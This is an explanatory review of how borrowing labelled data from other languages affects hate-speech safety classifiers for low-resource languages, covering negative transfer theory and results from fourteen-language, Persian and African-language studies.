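# Pooling data from other languages and sources to train safety classifiers for low-resource languages

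## Why small languages borrow training data, and how borrowing can hurt

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not. Social media companies run these classifiers on users' posts, and either remove flagged posts or send them to a human reviewer. Chatbot developers run them on users' messages and the chatbot's answers, and classifiers used this way are also called guard models. In both settings, people label example texts as harmful or harmless under a written policy, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match those labels.

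Few languages have enough labelled posts to train a safety classifier. Hateful or threatening posts are rare, so annotators have to read a great deal to find a few hundred. They also need to know the dialect, slang and local politics well enough to spot insults that no dictionary lists. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the crowd-sourced fact-checking notes on X, attributes the weak performance of moderation systems outside English to the concentration of training data and model development in a few languages. Some tools cover only one language, such as the content-labelling model in *CoPE* (2025), which was trained and tested only on English. *CoPE* acknowledges that an organisation working in another language must either use an unvalidated system or carry on with less effective tools.

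In this literature, a low-resource language is one with little text and few labelled examples available for training. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), an interview study with 22 AI specialists, covers Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, which are all low-resource despite having millions of speakers. Moderation error rates are typically high in all four.

Human reviewers do not fill the gap. Using the staffing figures that Twitter reported for late 2023, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the share of hateful tweets moderators could review ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German, neither of which is a small language. Facebook had two people reviewing content in Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, before the anti-Muslim riots of 2018, according to a consultancy's finding cited in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity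 in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups.

Classifiers are taking over more of the work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is cutting back on outside moderators. The often-repeated figure of nine in ten tasks comes from the Financial Times, as cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and applies to certain content types by the end of 2026. Reported language coverage has grown too. Facebook's hate-speech detection worked in 40 languages according to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020). Meta (2026) now claims to cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before its newest systems, but its announcement gives no error rates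 for any language.

### Borrowing, and how to score it

A team that needs a classifier for a low-resource language can pay for more labels or borrow data from elsewhere. The target is the language or setting in which the classifier must work well. A source is any other dataset the team adds to help, such as hate speech in a neighbouring language, comments from a different platform, or an English collection run through machine translation. A source is unvetted if nobody has checked whether it is relevant to the target, as is often the case. Pooling means training one model on the target and source data together, as *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) does with hate speech in 14 languages.

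A training set of 300 labelled posts in the target language will contain most insults once or not at all. Labelled data from other languages can help fill these gaps. A multilingual language model, already trained on unlabelled text in many languages, tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so a label on a Hindi threat can provide some information about a Marathi one. Testing whether it provides enough requires a comparison with the target-only baseline, which is the same kind of model trained on the target data alone.

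Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because harmful posts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 test posts are harmful, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 90% accurate but catches no harmful posts. Most studies in this area therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here on a scale from 0 to 100. This average counts the rare class as much as the common one. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of posts in the class that were given its label), so it is low if either is low. The classifier that labels every post harmless scores 0 on the harmful class and about 95 on the harmless class, for a macro-F1 of 47. A classifier that catches 60 of the 100 harmful posts and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones is only slightly more accurate, at 92%, but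 it scores 60 and about 96 on the two classes, for a macro-F1 of 78.

Negative transfer is a result on the target that is worse with the sources than without them. The observation is older than today's language models: Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace it to experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues in 2005, who concluded that "transfer learning may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar". For years the term had no precise meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied one. Write $A$ for a training procedure, $S$ for the source data, $T$ for the target data and $R_T$ for the expected error on new target text. The negative transfer gap is

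$$R_T(A(S,T)) - R_T(A(\varnothing,T)),$$

the error of the procedure with the source data minus the error of the same procedure with no source data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. (With macro-F1, where higher is better, the sign flips: a baseline of 70 and a pooled score of 66 mean negative transfer of four points.)

To judge whether borrowed data hurts, Wang and colleagues compare the pooled model with a model trained on target data alone using the same procedure. They reject a comparison with the best model anyone can build from target data alone, because a pooled model might do worse simply because of a weaker training procedure, whatever the effect of the source data. Similarly, a moderation team that replaces a small Swahili classifier with a large pooled one changes both the model's size and its training data, so an improvement does not show that the borrowed data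 helped.

Under this definition, negative transfer also depends on how much target data there is. With no target labels, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any source improves on it. The baseline gets stronger as labels are added, and once they are plentiful, even a source that differs only slightly from the target can make the classifier worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that computing the gap requires labelled target data. A team that has none may therefore suffer negative transfer without being able to detect it.

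### Four ways for a source to do damage

Zhang and colleagues name four contributing factors: divergence between source and target, a training procedure without safeguards, poor source data and poor target data. The list is meant for every field from face detection to robotics, so for moderation it is more useful to look at specific mechanisms.

Borrowing hurts most directly when the source and target have different labelling rules. For example, a gaming platform's annotators might mark all profanity as harmful, while the target forum's policy forbids only threats and attacks on ethnic or religious groups. "Uninstall the game, you idiot" is then harmful in the source and acceptable in the target. No model can match both labels, and one trained on the pooled data will remove posts that the forum allows. Statisticians call this difference in rules model shift, and it means that the parameters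 that best fit the source differ from those that best fit the target. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of a source whose labels are random whatever the text. Such a source contains nothing to learn, and training on it will almost surely worsen the estimate of the target's rule.

Making the source and target text look alike to the model does not help. One popular family of methods does this by training the model's internal representation until a second network can no longer distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues show that if a source post has a label that no comparable target post would have, the alignment still forces some target post to share its representation, and that target post then gets the wrong label.

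Source and target data can also follow the same labeling rules but contain different kinds of text, which is called covariate shift. Suppose the source comes from football fan pages, where "snake" nearly always refers to a player who has left for a rival club, usually in an abusive post. The target is a farmers' group, where "snake" means the animal. Annotators from either community would give any post the same label. But the source has almost no posts about animals, so the model can fit the training data by treating "snake" as a sign of abuse, and it will then flag warnings about snakes in the maize field. A model trained on enough varied data would learn to use the rest of the sentence, but one trained on 300 farmers' posts and a large amount of football abuse may not.

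An inequality by Ben-David and colleagues, which the survey by Zhang and colleagues reproduces, puts these two mechanisms side by side. For any classifier $f$,

$$\epsilon_T(f) \le \epsilon_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(X_S, X_T) + \lambda.$$

A classifier's error on the target is at most its error on the source, plus half of $d$, a measure of how far apart the source and target texts are, plus a constant $\lambda$. The distance $d$ depends only on the texts, not their labels, so it captures covariate shift. The constant $\lambda$ reflects how badly the best single classifier does on source and target combined, and conflicting labelling rules increase it. A team with unlabelled target text can therefore estimate $d$ and still know nothing about $\lambda$. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a high value doesn't mean the classifier will do badly.

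A much larger source dataset can also harm performance in the target language. Training minimises the total loss, and in a simple pool every example counts equally. If a pool contains 500 labelled posts in the target language and 50,000 in English, the target language gets about 1% of the weight. A change to the model that fixes 300 English mistakes but creates 200 new ones in the target language reduces the total number of errors, so training will favour it, even though it adds errors on 40% of the target posts. The imbalance does no harm if the source and target agree and the model is flexible enough to fit both, but when they disagree even modestly, training favours the source.

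Finally, languages can compete for a single model's capacity, because they share a fixed number of parameters and those that serve one language well may serve another badly. Suppose a small model must cover English and a language that expresses contempt through word endings. If it trains on mostly English text, it may learn little about the endings and represent "our neighbours" and a sneering form of the same word almost identically.

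The classic evidence for this is Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov's *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020). They trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on each of six languages alone and one on each paired with English, then fine-tuned and tested every model in its non-English language. People had previously believed that sharing a model hurt the big languages and helped the small ones. The scores below are F1 for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. The last two rows come from a further test in which the researchers cut the French and Russian data to 100,000 sentences.

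| Language | Wikipedia sentences (millions) | Trained alone | Trained with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.2 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 13.1 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Arabic | 8.7 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Telugu | 0.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 |
| Swahili | 0.2 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| French, cut down | 0.1 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Russian, cut down | 0.1 | 82.4 | 82.7 |

Performance fell more for Telugu, which has hardly any text, than for any of the large languages, but it rose for Swahili. The French and Russian results fit the idea that negative transfer is relative. Adding English data hurt both languages when their full datasets were used but helped when their own data was scarce, because the models trained on that smaller data alone had begun to overfit.

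When the researchers gave each language its own copy of some layers, Telugu recovered from 76.2 to 81.2, as one would expect if limited capacity in the shared parameters had caused the drop. But the separate layers also removed most of what Telugu could gain from English data. With them, a model fine-tuned only on English and then tested on Telugu fell from 45.2 to 12.5. Adding a related language did not reverse the losses either. Hindi scored slightly lower when Marathi was added to the English–Hindi model (87.8 against 88.3), and adding Kannada to the English–Telugu model changed Telugu's score by 0.2 points.

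Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov call competition for capacity only a potential cause, and they deliberately used small models. A far larger model, trained on 100 languages, scored 80.5 on Telugu, closer to the small Telugu-only model's 82.1 but still below it. The study tested name-finding, grammatical tagging and question answering, none of which involved harmful content, and it mixed languages in the unlabelled text, before any fine-tuning. It is good evidence that a low-resource language can do worse when it shares a model, but weak evidence about how much sharing would hurt a Telugu hate-speech classifier today.

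### How close must a source be?

All of this leaves open how much difference is too much. The simplest case that has an exact answer involves a single number. Suppose a team wants to know the rate at which some ambiguous phrase is harmful in the target language. It has $n_0$ labelled uses of the phrase from the target and $n_1$ from a source, and the true rates differ by $h$. If the phrase is harmful in 30% of target uses and 35% of source uses, then $h = 0.05$. Each label is a noisy reading of the rate, and to keep the arithmetic clean the noise has variance 1. (Real yes-or-no labels have a variance of at most 1/4, which would at least halve the limits on $h$ below and leave the pattern alone.)

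Averaging the target labels alone gives an expected squared error of $1/n_0$. Averaging everything gives

$$\frac{1}{n_0+n_1} + \left(\frac{n_1 h}{n_0+n_1}\right)^2.$$

The first term is noise, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second is bias: the source pulls the average towards its own rate, in proportion to its share of the data. Setting the pooled error below $1/n_0$ and simplifying leaves a short condition. Pooling helps only if

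$$h^2 < \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

With 100 target labels and 900 source labels, the limit on $h$ is about 0.105. Pooling with a source at $h = 0.05$ cuts the error from 0.010 to 0.003, while a source at $h = 0.2$ raises it to 0.033, more than three times the baseline. The more target data there is, the closer a source must be. With 1,000 target labels and the same 900 source labels, the limit drops to about 0.046, and the source at $h = 0.05$ becomes slightly harmful. Adding more data from a distant source doesn't make it useful. With 100 target labels, the limit falls toward 0.1 as $n_1$ grows beyond 900, so a source at $h = 0.2$ stays harmful.

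A source is called informative if it is close enough that adding it helps, which in this example means inside the limit. Simple pooling is crude, however, because it gives the 900 borrowed labels nine tenths of the weight whatever their quality. At $h = 0.2$, giving the source average a weight of about one fifth would reduce the error to 0.008, which is better than the baseline. For any known $h$, some positive weight on the source average beats using the target alone. An oracle, a hypothetical method that is told in advance how far away each source is, would therefore never suffer negative transfer here.

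In practice, teams have to estimate $h$ from the same labels, and the obvious estimate is the difference between the two averages. Its standard error, the typical size of its miss, is $\sqrt{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$, which is also the break-even limit. A source at the limit therefore differs from the target by only one standard error, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A wrong decision there does little harm, because pooling and not pooling perform about equally well, but it does more harm a little further out. With 100 target and 900 source labels, a conventional significance test at the 5% level would miss a true difference of 0.2 about half the time, and pooling such a source more than triples the error. Labelling more target text makes the estimate more precise, but it lowers the limit by the same factor.

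## Fourteen languages pooled into one hate-speech classifier

For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Zahra Bokaei, Walid Magdy and Bonnie Webber of the University of Edinburgh took one public hate-speech dataset in each of fourteen languages. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset as a baseline, then trained the same model on all fourteen together. Pooling improved results in seven languages and worsened them in the other seven. No language gained more than 5 points of macro-F1, while Persian and Malay each lost 16.

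### The data and the four set-ups

Most of the datasets consist of tweets, with some comments from Facebook and YouTube, and most date from 2016 to 2023. The English collection has 360,494 items and the Malay one has 5,014. To keep English from dominating the pool, the researchers cut the larger collections to about 9,000 training examples each, half of them hateful. The training sets for Hindi, Malay, Korean, Chinese and Persian are smaller because those collections had too few hateful examples. The smallest is Persian, with 2,060 training examples from a collection of 7,000. Where the original annotators had used finer categories, the researchers counted only hate as harmful and treated tweets marked as merely offensive or abusive as harmless.

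The test sets have about 1,000 items in the larger languages but only 230 in Persian, where a one-point difference in macro-F1 corresponds to roughly two tweets. About half the items in most test sets are hateful. Hateful posts are rare on a real feed, so the same classifiers would raise many more false alarms there for every hateful post they caught.

The main model was LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned it for up to ten passes through the data, stopping early if the score on held-out validation data stopped improving. They repeated every run with five random seeds and averaged the results. The standard deviations are all below one point, but they reflect only the randomness of training and not the chance involved in which 230 Persian tweets were chosen for the test set.

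They trained the model in four ways:

- **Own language:** one classifier per language, trained on that language's data alone. This is the target-only baseline.
- **Full pool:** one classifier trained on all fourteen training sets, about 97,000 examples.
- **Balanced pool:** one classifier trained on 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless examples from each language, 28,000 in all.
- **Clusters:** one classifier for each of five small groups of languages.

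To find the groups, the researchers ran each language's own classifier on all fourteen test sets and looked for languages whose classifiers did well on one another's test sets. They settled on Persian–Arabic–Urdu–Indonesian, Urdu–Hindi–Bengali, Indonesian–Malay, Korean–Chinese and English–French–Spanish–German. Turkish fitted none of the groups, although the published results list a cluster score of 90 for it.

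| Language | Training examples | Own language | Full pool | Change | Balanced pool | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | −16 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | −16 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | −13 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | −12 | 81 | 90 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | −4 | 89 | 93 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | −4 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | −3 | 76 | 78 |
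| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | +2 | 91 | (90) |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | +2 | 83 | 85 |
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | +2 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | +2 | 94 | 96 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | +3 | 87 | 90 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | +4 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | +5 | 92 | 96 |

Averaged over all fourteen languages, full pooling cost 3.4 points. The seven losing languages lost 9.7 points on average, and the seven winners gained 2.9. (The prose of *When Does Hate Transfer?* puts the average loss of the lower-resource languages at 5.43 and the average gain from clusters at 5.62. Neither figure follows from the published scores, which give a cluster gain of about 2.9 over all fourteen languages.)

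Without a baseline trained only on the target language, a team could easily have missed the damage from pooling. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 55 on Persian, 56 on Malay, 53 on Bengali and 67 on Hindi without fine-tuning. The pooled classifier beat it in all four languages, so comparing only those two would have made pooling look successful.

### Why did four languages lose so much?

Small datasets may well contribute to these drops, since Persian and Malay are among the three smallest, but they can't fully explain them. Bengali had 9,007 training examples, as many as English or German, and still lost 13 points, while Korean had only 3,065 and lost 4.

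The small languages may also have had too little weight in training, since Persian supplied only about 2% of the full pool. The balanced pool tests this by giving every language a 7% share. It keeps 2,000 of the 2,060 Persian training examples, so the only real change for Persian is that the other languages make up less of the pool. Persian's share more than tripled, but it recovered only 3 of the 16 points it had lost.

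Balancing helped Hindi much more, shrinking its loss from 12 points to 4 even though it discarded more than half of Hindi's training data. Malay improved by one point. Bengali's result is harder to interpret because balancing removed 7,000 of its examples, which may explain some of its remaining loss. Malay was still 15 points down after balancing, Persian 13 and Bengali 10, although the researchers write that balancing gave most of the lower-resource languages small gains and left the others near their baselines.

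Competition between languages for the model's capacity looks less likely here than in the small bilingual models that Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov trained. The Edinburgh researchers repeated their experiments with Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B, two Google models with about half as many parameters. If the fourteen languages had been competing for too few parameters, pooling should have hurt the smaller models more. It hurt them slightly less, with the same four languages losing 10 to 14 points with Gemma-3 and 9 to 12 with Gemma-4. The models also differ in the text they were trained on before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives the capacity explanation no support.

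For each of the four languages, a classifier trained on a single other language scored as high as one trained on the language's own data. The Urdu classifier scored 79 on Bengali and 85 on Hindi, the Arabic one scored 80 on Persian, and the Indonesian one scored 78 on Malay. (The researchers describe the Arabic and Indonesian classifiers as better than the Persian one on Persian, but they scored 80 and 79, and the Persian one scored 80.) The full pool therefore contained two datasets, Urdu and Bengali, that were each enough for a score of 79 on Bengali, but the classifier trained on all fourteen datasets scored 66.

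This is the study's most useful result for source screening. The pool contained good sources, but the rest of the data more than cancelled their benefit. A perfect screening method would have kept the Urdu data for Bengali and dropped or down-weighted most of the rest. However, nobody knows which of the other datasets did the harm, because the researchers did not remove languages from the full pool one at a time.

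Conflicting labelling rules could explain it. The Urdu dataset counts profanity and vulgar insults as hate, while most of the others require an attack on a group. One Malay tweet labelled as hate complains about drivers who crowd motorcyclists. In principle, a large model can distinguish Malay from German and learn a separate rule for each. But the pooled model's training also stopped at the same point for all fourteen languages, which may not have been a good point for Malay.

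### Does similarity between languages predict transfer?

If facts about the languages predicted relevance, a team could screen its sources before labelling anything. The researchers tested three possible predictors on the 182 pairs of different languages in their matrix. For each, they computed a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

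Linguistic similarity had the strongest correlation with the rankings, at 0.46. This measure compares languages by grammatical and genealogical features from a public database. Overlap between the two datasets' collection years came next, at 0.35, and difference in dataset size had a weak correlation of −0.19. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, and there are large exceptions. For example, Indonesian and Persian belong to unrelated families, yet the Indonesian classifier scored 79 on Persian.

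Transfer also depends on direction, which a similarity score can't reflect because it is the same both ways. Indonesian and Malay have a similarity of 0.92, but Indonesian data scored 78 on Malay and Malay data only 63 on Indonesian. The researchers attribute the gap to the small amount of Malay hate data.

Even the 0.46 correlation is less trustworthy than its tiny p-value suggests. The 182 pairs are not independent, because each language appears in 26 of them. English, French, Spanish and German are related, but their datasets also share a compiling team and a collection period, so it is hard to tell which of these factors explains the high scores among them. The correlations also use raw scores, so any source looks good on an easy target. English reached 96 with its own data and Korean only 75, so a score of 70 is 26 points below that baseline for English but only 5 below it for Korean.

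Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) show in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* how badly such an association can mislead. They fine-tuned seven models on Arabic reading-comprehension questions and tested them on three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). One model gained 44 points on Hebrew but also 33 on French, so much of the Hebrew gain probably didn't come from the shared language family. The models that started out weak gained a lot on every language, apparently because they were learning the format of the questions. The related languages also had lower starting scores, and so more room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for this, the related languages gained 8 points less than the unrelated ones.

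Evidence from a task closer to hate-speech detection than reading comprehension gives more support to the idea that language similarity helps transfer. *Language Models Are Polyglots* (Eronen et al., 2026) tested transfer between eight languages on four tasks, including abusive-language identification, and found better transfer between more similar languages across tasks and models.

The largest matrix of transfer scores comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from unlabelled text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) scored 38 languages against one another by how much longer a model takes to learn a target language when half its training text is in another language. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. On their scale, zero means no transfer and negative scores mean interference. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, while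 pairs that do not averaged −0.39. Pairs from the same language family also scored higher than pairs from different families.

That pattern doesn't carry over neatly to hate speech. Urdu suffered interference from every other language in the *ATLAS* matrix, yet it gained 3 points in the hate-speech pool and was the best single source for both Hindi and Bengali. A shared script can't explain that transfer, because the Urdu dataset is typed in Latin letters and Hindi and Bengali each have their own script.

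*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the *ATLAS* scores from databases of grammatical features, using the 24 languages with good coverage. A single similarity score, the kind of measure that reached 0.46 in the hate-speech study, had almost no correlation with transfer (0.037). A more flexible model given 387 separate features reached 0.705 for pairs with one language it had not seen, but about 0.41 when both languages were new. A control using only facts such as script, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, and with so few languages the study could not establish that the grammatical features were better.

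All these correlations concern how well a source works in place of target data, or how fast a model learns. But a moderation team that already has 2,000 labelled Persian tweets needs to know what happens when it adds a source to them. In the simple averaging example, the effect depended on the amount of target data as well as on the distance, and no measure of similarity between languages includes that amount.

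### Explicit hate transfers better than implicit hate

The researchers also read individual posts to see what the classifiers had learned from other languages' data. Classifiers could detect crude, open hatred across almost any distance between languages. For example, one trained only on Persian caught a French post that combined a death wish with a racial slur, although the two languages belong to different clusters.

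The classifiers did worse on posts that relied on background knowledge. A Spanish-trained classifier caught Chinese posts that insulted feminists outright, but it missed one that belittled women by claiming that the family of a Tang dynasty emperor's consort had ruined his reputation. The Korean-trained classifier did much better on posts like that. The Urdu-trained classifier often missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali-trained one caught. The Urdu data is full of slurs and direct attacks on named targets, while the Bengali and Hindi data contains more irony and ambiguity.

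The Urdu-trained classifier also missed local sarcasm, yet it scored 79 on Bengali, 13 points above the full pool. This makes it doubtful that Bengali's loss came from the pooled model learning the open slurs that the fourteen languages share and forgetting local sarcasm. The evidence that open slurs transfer better than sarcasm also comes from hand-picked examples, with no count of how often each kind of post transferred, and only some of the datasets label implicit hate. The researchers hypothesize more broadly that shared culture helps hate-speech data transfer.

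The distinction still matters for a team choosing sources, because two classifiers with the same macro-F1 can miss different posts. The one trained on data from other languages or sources is likely to miss posts that only local readers understand.

### What the clusters can and cannot show

Training on clusters beat or matched the own-language baseline in every language. For the European languages, it made little difference compared with pooling everything, and English did a point better in the full pool. The cluster classifiers did much better than the fully pooled one in languages where full pooling had hurt, by 19 points in Persian, 18 in Malay and 17 in both Bengali and Hindi.

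The researchers chose the clusters using test-set scores and then evaluated the cluster classifiers on the same test sets, so the result is weaker evidence for source screening than it appears. They acknowledge that it is "confirmatory rather than a prediction on independent data". The reuse probably did not inflate the scores much, because some differences between sources are large. Training on Arabic data gives a score of 80 on Persian, compared with 56 for English data, and a fresh test set would almost certainly put them in the same order.

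The larger problem is that another team could not follow the method, because the clusters were picked by eye, with no cut-off for how high a score must be. Urdu and Indonesian each ended up in two clusters, with a single cluster score reported for both. A team adding Sinhala to the matrix would need labelled Sinhala posts to fill in the Sinhala row, and would then have to decide which scores were high enough.

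There is also no control group of randomly chosen languages. The clusters contain two to four languages and the full pool contains fourteen, so differences in their scores could come from the number of languages or from which ones were chosen. Training on random groups of the same size as the clusters would have separated these effects. If a random trio had also brought Bengali to about 83, the lesson would be to pool fewer languages, and choosing them carefully would matter less.

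The researchers also tested the three largest clusters by removing one language from a cluster's training data, training on the others and testing on the missing language. This could show whether a cluster helps a language that contributes no labels of its own, which would be valuable to a team with no labeled data. But the held-out language's scores were in the matrix when the researchers drew the clusters, so they are wrong to argue that each language benefits from "a cluster it did not help define".

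The results of this check are hard to accept. In the Persian–Arabic–Urdu–Indonesian cluster, all four scores are identical to those of the full cluster, including the variation between seeds, which would mean that deleting 9,005 Arabic examples had no effect on the Arabic score. In the European cluster, the classifier scored 93 on German without any German training data. A classifier trained only on English had scored 69 on German, so adding Spanish and French data would have to raise the score by 24 points and make the classifier better at German than one trained on 9,008 German examples. The researchers do not explain the jump.

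The check uses lower baselines than the main results for Hindi (80 instead of 85) and Bengali (70 instead of 79). The cluster without the target language beats these lower baselines by 3 points in each language, but it falls below the main baselines by 2 points in Hindi and 6 in Bengali. Those losses are more believable for a classifier trained with no labels in the language it is tested on, and they would still be a respectable result.

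The Gemma experiments provide stronger evidence. Both models produced the same five clusters, and cluster training raised scores by an average of 2.4 points with Gemma-3 and 2.1 with Gemma-4. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to LLaMA. But these runs used the same datasets and test sets, so they can't show whether the pattern comes from the languages or from the particular datasets. The study has only one dataset per language. Its Bengali data is a single collection of YouTube and Facebook comments, labelled by one team under one set of instructions, and a second Bengali dataset might have fallen into a different cluster.

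### An earlier test on Persian

Choosing sources before seeing any scores would be a fairer test of screening. The same researchers came closer to this a year earlier in *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2025). They picked Arabic and Indonesian as sources for their cultural ties to Persian, and English as a well-resourced comparison. They took 8,050 examples from each language and trained Llama 3 on various combinations. The scores below are F1 for the hate class alone, on Persian tweets.

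| Training data | Without Persian | With Persian added |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62 |
| English | 57 | 59 |
| Arabic | 81 | 87 |
| Indonesian | 86 | 86 |
| Arabic and Indonesian | 93 | 91 |

Arabic and Indonesian data did far better than the same amount of English data. Indonesian has little in common with Persian, which suggests that grammatical similarity isn't the explanation. Bokaei and colleagues noticed that hate in the Persian, Arabic and Indonesian datasets tends to concern religion and politics, while the English dataset focuses more on sexual orientation and ethnicity. This difference would be a case of covariate shift. English data still helped with other categories. For example, adding it to the Persian data raised F1 for vulgar tweets from 57 to 80.

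The Persian-only score of 62 makes the gains look bigger than they are, because that classifier had to sort tweets into hate, violence, vulgarity and neutral, whereas the Indonesian runs only had to separate hate from everything else. The easier task can account for much of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no training on the data, went from 54 to 72 on hate when the researchers gave it a two-way choice. In the 2026 study, the Persian-only classifier also faced a two-way choice and reached a macro-F1 of 80, level with the Arabic-trained one.

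## Fifteen African languages, and what a few local labels are worth

In *AFRIHATE*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built a new pool of 90,437 tweets in fifteen African languages, which native speakers labelled under one scheme. The fourteen-language pool, by contrast, combined datasets that separate teams had built for different purposes. Training on all fifteen African languages together improved results slightly for most of them and a lot for Algerian Arabic. Hausa had the largest loss, at 3.5 points of macro-F1.

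### How speakers of the languages built the data

Annotators labeled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral. Hateful tweets attack people over an attribute such as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability or religion. Abusive tweets are insulting or offensive but don't attack people over such an attribute, and neutral tweets are neither hateful nor abusive.

Twitter's data service recognised only Amharic and Tigrinya among the fifteen languages, so the researchers searched for tweets in the others by keyword, hashtag, location and account. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive and controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked out the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

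Keywords still brought in a lot of harmless text. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot round were neutral. For eight languages, speakers therefore first selected the tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a batch.

The usual crowd-work platforms had no annotators for these languages, so the team trained between 3 and 11 native speakers for each one, and another native speaker checked quality. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its final label. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

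Swahili has 21,092 tweets and Nigerian Pidgin 10,599, while most of the others have between 3,700 and 6,600. One of the two Arabic dialects has only 1,250. The published tables are inconsistent about which one, but it is probably Algerian Arabic, whose scores are low and unstable. The mix of classes varies even more. Hate makes up 58% of the Tigrinya tweets and about 3% of those in isiZulu and Yorùbá, and only 5% of the Twi tweets are neutral. Every test set has at least 100 tweets of each class, so Yorùbá, with 150 hateful tweets in total, had at most 50 left for training and validation.

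### One classifier for all fifteen

The main comparison used AfroXLMR-76L, an open language model whose pretraining text covered all fifteen languages. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each language and another on all of the roughly 62,500 training tweets. They also prompted GPT-4o with definitions of the three classes and 20 labelled examples. The scores below are macro-F1 from a single run, with changes calculated before rounding. The last column shows the effect of joint training averaged over five runs.

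| Language | Training tweets | Own language | All fifteen | Change | GPT-4o | Change, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 716 | 57.1 | 69.0 | +11.9 | 73.7 | +9.8 |
| Twi | 2,564 | 58.3 | 63.7 | +5.4 | 62.6 | +2.0 |
| isiZulu | 2,940 | 81.0 | 84.3 | +3.4 | 70.6 | +2.2 |
| isiXhosa | 2,502 | 79.4 | 81.6 | +2.2 | 57.7 | +2.4 |
| Tigrinya | 3,547 | 72.3 | 74.5 | +2.1 | 56.2 | +1.3 |
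| Yorùbá | 3,336 | 57.4 | 59.4 | +2.1 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
| Amharic | 3,467 | 73.8 | 75.6 | +1.7 | 65.7 | +0.9 |
| Somali | 3,174 | 59.5 | 60.9 | +1.4 | 62.9 | +1.2 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3,240 | 78.0 | 79.1 | +1.0 | 75.9 | +0.7 |
| Igbo | 3,419 | 88.0 | 88.3 | +0.3 | 76.9 | +0.3 |
| Oromo | 3,517 | 70.1 | 69.9 | −0.1 | 65.3 | +1.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,302 | 78.0 | 77.1 | −0.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 7,416 | 65.4 | 63.7 | −1.7 | 63.5 | +0.8 |
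| Hausa | 4,566 | 81.5 | 78.1 | −3.5 | 59.4 | −0.6 |
| Swahili | 14,760 | – | 89.5 | – | 83.3 | −0.5 |

(The published own-language scores for Swahili duplicate those for Igbo, presumably by mistake. The five-run scores also seem to weight each class by its size, although the researchers call them macro-F1. The own-language classifier for Twi scores 77 on that scale and 58 on the other.)

Over five runs, joint training raised scores for twelve languages, left Kinyarwanda unchanged and lowered Hausa and Swahili by about half a point each. The average gain was 1.6 points, or 1.0 without Algerian Arabic. Nigerian Pidgin lost 1.7 points in the single run but gained 0.8 over five, so the smaller changes in the table may be mostly noise.

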